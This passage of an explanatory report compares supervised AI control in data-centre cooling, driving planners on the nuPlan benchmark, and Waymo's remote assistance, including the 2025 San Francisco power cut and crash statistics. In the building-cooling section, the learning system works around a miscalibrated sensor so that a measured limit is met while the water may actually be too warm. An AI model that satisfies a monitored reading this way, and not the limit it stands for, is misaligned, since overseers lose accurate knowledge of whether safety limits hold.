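| B | 460 ± 10 | 24.2 ± 0.4 | Allowed, scores 470 and wins |
| C | 440 ± 10 | 24.6 ± 0.9 | Removed, because 24.6 + 0.9 exceeds 25 |
| D | 450 ± 40 | 23.5 ± 0.5 | Allowed, scores 490 |

A planner that used only the averages would choose C. If C were unavailable, it would choose D, whose forecast of low energy use is doubtful. Penalising uncertainty makes the planner less likely to choose a setting because of a forecast error. But the ten networks learn from the same records, so they can all make the same error, which would not show up as uncertainty.

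In 5% of cycles, the building version reverses the energy penalty and favours settings that look promising but uncertain, because trying them produces useful training data. These settings must still pass the filter for safety limits.

Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and it switches off automatically if the software violates a safety constraint. In both cases the plant returns to its ordinary rules, so a failure may reduce the savings but the cooling continues. Software agents often lack such a fallback, because stopping halfway through a task may do damage.

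### The savings under direct control

According to Gamble and Gao, the system improved efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later. They measured the electricity used per unit of cooling and compared it with performance before AI control. They credit the improvement to training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. There was no control group over the same months, so changes in weather or equipment could also have contributed. Their graph plots a twelve-month trailing average although it covers less than a year, and they do not explain which months each point includes.

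It is also unclear whether "before AI control" includes the period when operators followed recommendations. If it does, the 30% is in addition to any savings from the recommendations; otherwise, it may include those savings.

Google kept the system within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings in return for safety and reliability. It planned to widen the range later, so 30% was not necessarily the most the method could save.

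### Two buildings on alternate days

Luo and colleagues worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems, to run a better-controlled comparison. The two sites were a chiller plant serving several university buildings and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the learning system and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for three months. The researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

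The learning system used 9% less energy than Trane's rule-based controller at the university and 13% less at the commercial site. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so savings might be larger at an average plant. The savings grew during the test, which could reflect more training data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather. They were smaller on hot days with heavy loads, probably because a controller has fewer options when equipment is near full capacity. Both controllers sometimes exceeded the limits on measured quantities, at comparable rates.

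Measured savings can depend heavily on how much of a building a test covers. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated a controller that lowered the heating in a quarter of a building. That quarter's bill fell by $1.83, or 18%, but heat leaked in from the rest of the building, whose bill rose by $1.21. The real saving was $0.62, about 1.5% of the whole bill. Of 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings, only 34 involved control of a whole building, and none of the other 46 explicitly corrected for this leakage. Luo and colleagues largely avoided the problem by controlling and measuring entire chiller plants. But they did not count the energy used by the fans that distribute the cooled air, so their figures would miss any increase caused by warmer water.

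### What the engineers had to fix

The old controller's records were poor training data because its fixed rules had rarely varied many of the settings. Weather and load explained most of the changes in energy use, so networks trained on these records could predict it well without taking the settings into account, which made them useless for planning. The uncertainty filter might not reveal this fault, because ten networks that all leave out the effect of a setting can still make similar predictions.

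Luo and colleagues found the fault by testing the networks against relationships that engineers already knew, for example that two chillers use more energy than one when the load is low. They then used these tests as the main criterion for deploying a new network, even when this meant accepting a higher average prediction error. They also stopped training on the old controller's records, although these outnumbered the learning system's own by about ten to one.

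Writing down the safety limits was also difficult. The system had to obey 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on measured quantities. Facility managers could easily recognize a violation but had never had to list every one in advance. Some constraints conflicted and left the software with no permitted action, so control went back to the ordinary rules. Others barred the learning system from actions that the old controller took routinely, and the engineers worked with Trane to relax them.

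The forecasts covered only the next 15 minutes, but a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. The engineers therefore wrote rules for how many chillers to run and left the other settings to the planner.

The system also learned to work around a badly calibrated sensor. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared water pipe, where the upper limit was 45°F. The system set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the shared reading to 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the shared sensor is accurate. If that sensor read too low, the same behaviour would make the water too warm without any recorded violation.

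### Results from other operators

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021 in one data centre region. The software was trained in a physics-based simulator, where a bad setting cannot overheat real servers, and now directly sets how much air the fans supply. Meta reports average reductions of 20% in supply-fan energy and 4% in water use. At the time of publication, it was extending the system to other existing data centres.

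Zhan and colleagues tested another learning system in a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The operator first let it control four of the eleven cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. It ran for more than 2,000 hours without breaking a temperature limit and improved efficiency by 14% to 21% over conventional PID control. The efficiency figures cover only the air-cooling units inside the server rooms, so with all the units under its control the saving was about 1% of the servers' electricity use. The highest figures come from comparing one to two days in autumn with 14 hours of PID control in May. A longer test ran each controller for two weeks, but consecutively rather than on alternate days.

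The same team compared several methods on a test installation with 22 servers. Two of the rival learning methods used little energy but let the air exceed its temperature limit, a failure that a comparison of energy use alone would have missed.

By 2026, rapid swings in the power use of AI computing had created another use for forecasts. When thousands of processors start a job together, a PID controller reacts only after the coolant has warmed, which takes three to five minutes. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells cooling software, announced an agent that monitors the power drawn by the servers and adjusts the cooling before the heat arrives. Phaidra reported that in live tests with the cloud company CoreWeave and others, temperature overshoots were 75% to 80% smaller than under well-tuned PID control. Steadier temperatures could save energy by letting operators run warmer water, but the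 announcement gives no measured energy saving.

### Advice compared with direct control

Google's figures of 40% for advice and 30% for direct control do not show that automation reduced savings, because they come from different measures, baselines and periods, and Google did not randomly assign sites or days to advice or direct control. The 40% was measured in a test while the recommendations were in force. In everyday work, busy operators would probably have skipped some of them. If settings that save 40% were in force half the time, the average saving would be about 20%, less than a steady 30%. Direct control could therefore save more energy by applying every recommendation. Google has not published how many recommendations its operators applied, so nobody outside the company can check this.

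A fair test would randomly assign days to the ordinary rules, to recommendations for operators and to direct control, and record energy use, violations and staff time. The building experiments came close but did not test recommendations. No experiment removed the supervisors or the safety checks, and Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards without reporting how often each was needed. The savings therefore show that a supervised agent can beat fixed rules, but the experiments do not establish how much of its safety came from supervision. In the building experiments, people contributed a great deal before the software took over, by writing limits, tests and rules for the chillers.

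Most data-centre operators are still wary of direct control. In a survey of more than 600 operators by the Uptime Institute, a firm that inspects and rates data centres, about one in three said they would trust AI to control equipment, and 14% would trust it to change equipment configurations, IEEE Spectrum reports. The Uptime Institute (2025) found that most would let it analyse sensor data and predict maintenance needs. Expectations for AI in running data centres fell slightly the following year (Uptime Institute, 2026). Google's operators had worked with the recommendations before they asked for automation, and the Chinese operator handed over more cooling units only after the first four had run well. A period of advice or limited control may therefore help even a company that intends to automate, because operators can judge the software's choices while they can still easily reject them.

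## Driverless cars with remote human help

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, lets its cars request help from remote workers. If the software controlling a data centre's cooling fails, the plant returns to its ordinary rules, but a driverless taxi in traffic has no such fallback and nobody at the wheel.

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes how most driving systems work in stages. The car detects nearby road users, and a predictor forecasts where each will go. A planner then chooses the car's own path, and a controller turns that path into steering and braking. For example, if a cyclist is approaching a parked van, the predictor may forecast that she will move out into the lane within two seconds, so the planner brakes instead of overtaking. A fraction of a second later, the car repeats the process with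 new sensor readings. Some recent systems train one network to do all of this together.

### Why a forecast of a human driver is not a plan

A driving system can also forecast what a human driver would do in the car's place, and the car could simply follow the forecast path. Recordings of human driving supply plenty of training data for such forecasts, but even an accurate one can be a bad plan.

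Suppose a large branch has fallen on the road. Half of human drivers pass 2 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 2 metres to the right. A forecast that drivers will go straight ahead is always 2 metres off. A forecast that they will pass on one particular side is exactly right half the time and 4 metres off otherwise. If large errors count heavily, the straight-ahead forecast scores better, but a car that followed it would hit the branch.

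Errors also accumulate once the car acts on its forecasts. Human drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. After a small drift, the car is in a situation unlike those its predictor was trained on, so the next forecast is likely to be worse.

### A benchmark with two scores

Karnchanachari and colleagues built nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. It scores forecasting and driving separately, each from 0 to 100. For the forecasting score, the simulator replays a recording and measures how closely the planner's proposed path matches the human driver's over the next 8 seconds. For the driving score, the planner controls the car in a closed loop for 15 seconds, while other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car.

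The driving score is a weighted average of four measures: keeping enough time to avoid a collision (weight 5), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). The simulator then multiplies this average by penalties. A car with 0.6 for progress and 1 for everything else gets (5 + 5 × 0.6 + 4 + 2) / 16, or about 88 out of 100. If it also causes a crash with another vehicle, the penalty reduces the score to zero.

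Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used nuPlan to test a rule-based planner, a learned forecaster and a hybrid of the two. Their starting point was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for following the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = *a* × (1 − (*v* / *v*₀)ᵟ − (*m* / *s*)²),

where *a* is the maximum acceleration, *v* the current speed, *v*₀ the target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *m* the safety margin. The exponent δ sets how sharply the car eases off as it nears the target speed. Take a car doing 10 metres per second with a target of 15, a margin of 10 metres, an *a* of 1 and a δ of 4. With a gap of 40 metres it speeds up by 0.74 metres per second every second, and with a gap of 8 metres it slows down at about the same rate.

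The rule-based planner PDM-Closed uses model predictive control. It assumes that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction. It then combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to get 15 possible paths, simulates each for 4 seconds and chooses the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. If even that path would lead to a collision within 2 seconds, the car makes an emergency stop instead.

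The learned forecaster, PDM-Open, is a small neural network trained on about 177,000 examples of human driving. It predicts the car's path for the next 8 seconds from the centre line of the lane and the car's own movements over the past 2 seconds, without any information about other road users.

PDM-Hybrid starts with the path from PDM-Closed and adds learned corrections, but only to points more than 2 seconds ahead.

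| Planner | Driving, others react | Driving, others replay the recording | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (rules only) | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed (rules, with forecasts of others) | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PDM-Open (learned forecaster) | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 53 | 82 |
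| Exact copy of the human's path | 80 | 94 | 100 |

The planners that best forecast what human drivers would do were mostly the worst at driving. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its original value, its forecasting score rose from 38 to 48, but its driving score with reactive traffic fell from 77 to 54. PDM-Open had the highest forecasting score without knowing where the other vehicles were, so a high forecasting score doesn't show that a planner can deal with traffic. Even an exact copy of the human's path got a driving score of only 80 when other vehicles reacted, partly because the simulated controller sometimes drifted off the path. The other vehicles also no longer moved as they had when the human chose that path.

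### What the hybrid gained

PDM-Hybrid doubled the forecasting score of PDM-Closed, from 42 to 84. The two drove identically because the simulator's controller uses only the first 2 seconds of a planned path, and PDM-Hybrid's learned corrections start after that. When Dauner and colleagues let the corrections change the whole path, the forecasting score rose to 87 but the driving score fell from 92 to 58.

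An early version of the hybrid nevertheless won the 2023 nuPlan contest against 24 other teams, because the contest ranked entries by the average of the three scores. By the table's figures, PDM-Hybrid averages 90 and PDM-Closed 76, although a passenger could not tell them apart. The contest's runner-up averaged 87, with driving scores of 88 and 89, so PDM-Closed would probably have lost to it despite driving better.

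Forecasts of other road users did improve driving. Without them, PDM-Closed's driving score fell from 92 to 86, even though the forecasts simply assumed that everyone would carry on as before. Considering several speeds added four points, and considering several lane positions added three. The planner thus benefited from predictions of what might happen around the car, but not from a model that imitated the driver.

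Some of PDM-Closed's advantage may come from its scoring rule, which closely resembles nuPlan's own. SafePred had a similar advantage when its developers took its rules from the benchmarks. nuPlan also gave every planner the exact position of everything nearby, which real sensors cannot do. PDM-Closed never changed lanes. Karnchanachari and colleagues still judged in 2024 that learned planners could not surpass rule-based ones. The scores in the table are from 2023, so they don't indicate how the learned planners of 2025 and 2026 would compare.

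### What remote workers control

No person helped the simulated cars. Senator Markey's office wrote to seven companies about their cars on public roads, and the replies in 2026 described different uses of remote workers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, said that its workers can only advise, and that a lorry would pull off the road safely if nobody answered. Tesla described direct remote input, which can start only when the car is stationary and is subject to speed and acceleration limits.

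In its reply, Waymo said that its remote workers do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. They respond when a car sends a request, which may concern anything from a dirty cabin to a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the advice or delay acting on it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car holds back from a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. An answer usually takes seconds, which is too long to help with an imminent crash, so the car handles collision avoidance by itself.

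The one partial exception is when a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained worker could then make it move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, nobody had done this outside training.

At Waymo, remote workers advise and the car decides, which reverses the usual roles in an advisory design and lets a few people support many cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, which is about 340 miles an hour for each worker on duty.

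It is hard to judge how much the cars depend on this help, because Waymo treats the number of requests per mile and the share that change a car's plan as trade secrets. Waymo told Markey that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a worker answers. In 2025 an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed that the work fits the industry's definition of remote assistance, not remote driving. This supports Waymo's account of who controls the car but does not show how often a car would be stuck without a person.

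### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests in a short time that the workers fell behind.

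Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for remote help rose well above the usual number. Some cars waited for an answer at junctions with dark signals, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

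Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for such cases. Both accounts report more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, since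 one car could stop several times.

Waymo describes its remote help as advice, but a car that waits at a dark junction for an answer before it moves is in effect asking for approval. How soon it moves then depends on how quickly people respond. If 70 workers each take 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If 168 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 28 a minute. After ten minutes, the queue holds 280 cars and a new request waits two minutes for a worker. Demand 20% above capacity can therefore turn a delay of seconds into a stop long enough for the regulator to count.

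Staffing for average demand works when cars need help at unrelated times, but the power cut caused hundreds of cars to need it at once. The delays may also have led to more requests, because stationary cars add to congestion and make junctions harder for other cars to interpret.

Stopping was a cautious choice for each car, but it harmed the city. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to solve if the company treats each car as independent. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as cars began having problems. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and reduces the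 number of available cars if necessary. This limits demand on them before a queue forms, but Zoox gave no evidence of how well it works in an emergency.

### Fewer questions from the cars

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the power cut, it mostly reduced the need for them. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert so managers can act earlier. Waymo told the city that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but did not say how many people it had added.

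Google's engineers handled a similar problem the same way when copying cooling recommendations became too much work for operators. But a wrong decision at a junction can injure someone within seconds. Waymo reported no incidents at the 7,000 dark signals, which is encouraging, but a worker confirmed some of those crossings, so they do not show how safely the cars cross without confirmation. Even 7,000 unaided crossings without a crash would be compatible with a true rate as high as about one crash in 2,300.

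The new settings address a danger that Waymo has already seen, but a flood or an earthquake might confuse many cars in a different way and fill the queue again. The fire department and the emergency managers asked Waymo to feed the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into its software, which could help in any emergency. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not commit to this. From July 2026, a California law requires operators of driverless cars to let emergency crews reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

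### The crash record

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

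The human figures come from police records of crashes in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary by district. A peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles used the same approach. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

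Waymo's cars had 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers after 127 million miles and 94% fewer after 220 million. Quartz reported the 94% figure along with critics' calls for more independent evaluations. The later total includes the earlier miles, so the two results are not independent. The latest figure means about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Two more crashes would have lowered the reduction to 91%, so the estimate is fairly robust. Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

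The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Chance alone could have put the count anywhere between about 49 (a 75% reduction) and 82 (a 59% reduction).

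The method probably understates Waymo's advantage. Police records miss some human crashes because many people don't report them when they should, while the researchers counted every Waymo crash that seemed serious enough to report. IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The results for single cities agree less well.

| City | IIHS: crashes a person would report | Waymo: crashes with any injury |
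|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |

The Austin exception is based on little data, because Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024. The later Austin figure covers 21 million miles. The gap in San Francisco is harder to explain. The two columns count different crashes in different years, and minor collisions may be common in dense traffic even when injuries are rare. The baseline may also matter. The human injury rate that Waymo uses for comparison in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix, partly because of how Waymo weights districts.

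All these baselines include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and many older cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that tested whether newer cars explain its lower claim rate. It found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference. Sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter baseline, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

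### Which part earns the gain

Crash rates compare human drivers with a whole system, which includes sensors, forecasts, a planner that keeps to the speed limit, detailed maps, remote workers and managers who can suspend the service. Waymo credits remote assistance with helping it to expand safely, but the crash figures don't show how many crashes, if any, that help prevented. They also combine data from years of different software versions. As with any hybrid, measuring each part's contribution fairly would require comparisons, such as running the same cars on the same roads with and without remote help.

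Most of the safety benefit probably comes from the car, since remote workers take no part in avoiding collisions. The benefit is also largest in crashes where the car's own decisions matter most. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often.

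Automatic emergency braking is a familiar example of a person driving with a predictor but no driving agent. It forecasts a collision and brakes if the driver does not. Waymo cites a reduction of about 50% in crashes where the equipped car hits the one in front, compared with 91% for its own cars. The two numbers come from different studies with different baselines, so the gap is only suggestive. Emergency braking also does little about other kinds of crash, which make up about three quarters of the total.

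The best evidence of how much a human supervisor contributes comes from an earlier stage of testing. In 2019 Waymo's cars drove about 6 million miles around Phoenix with a trained operator behind the wheel. Engineers later simulated what would have happened if the operators had not taken over. There were 47 real and simulated collisions and minor contacts in total, including a few from 65,000 driverless miles. Of the 47, 29 happened only in the simulation, so the operators prevented an estimated 62%.

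The simulation had to assume how other road users would have behaved, and Waymo's software has changed a lot since, but the result shows that a supervisor can greatly improve an agent's safety. Those operators watched the road continuously and could brake at once, whereas a remote worker sees a situation only after the car sends a request. The 62% therefore does not measure the value of remote help.

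Crash statistics also miss harm that involves no collision. None of these comparisons includes the ambulance that waited 40 minutes during the power cut. Such delays may be a better measure of remote assistance than crashes, because it is mainly meant to get cars moving again. Waymo logs every interaction between a worker and a car, so it could simulate each request without the worker's answer, much as it did for the operators in Phoenix. It could then measure how many crashes and minutes of blocked road the answers prevented.
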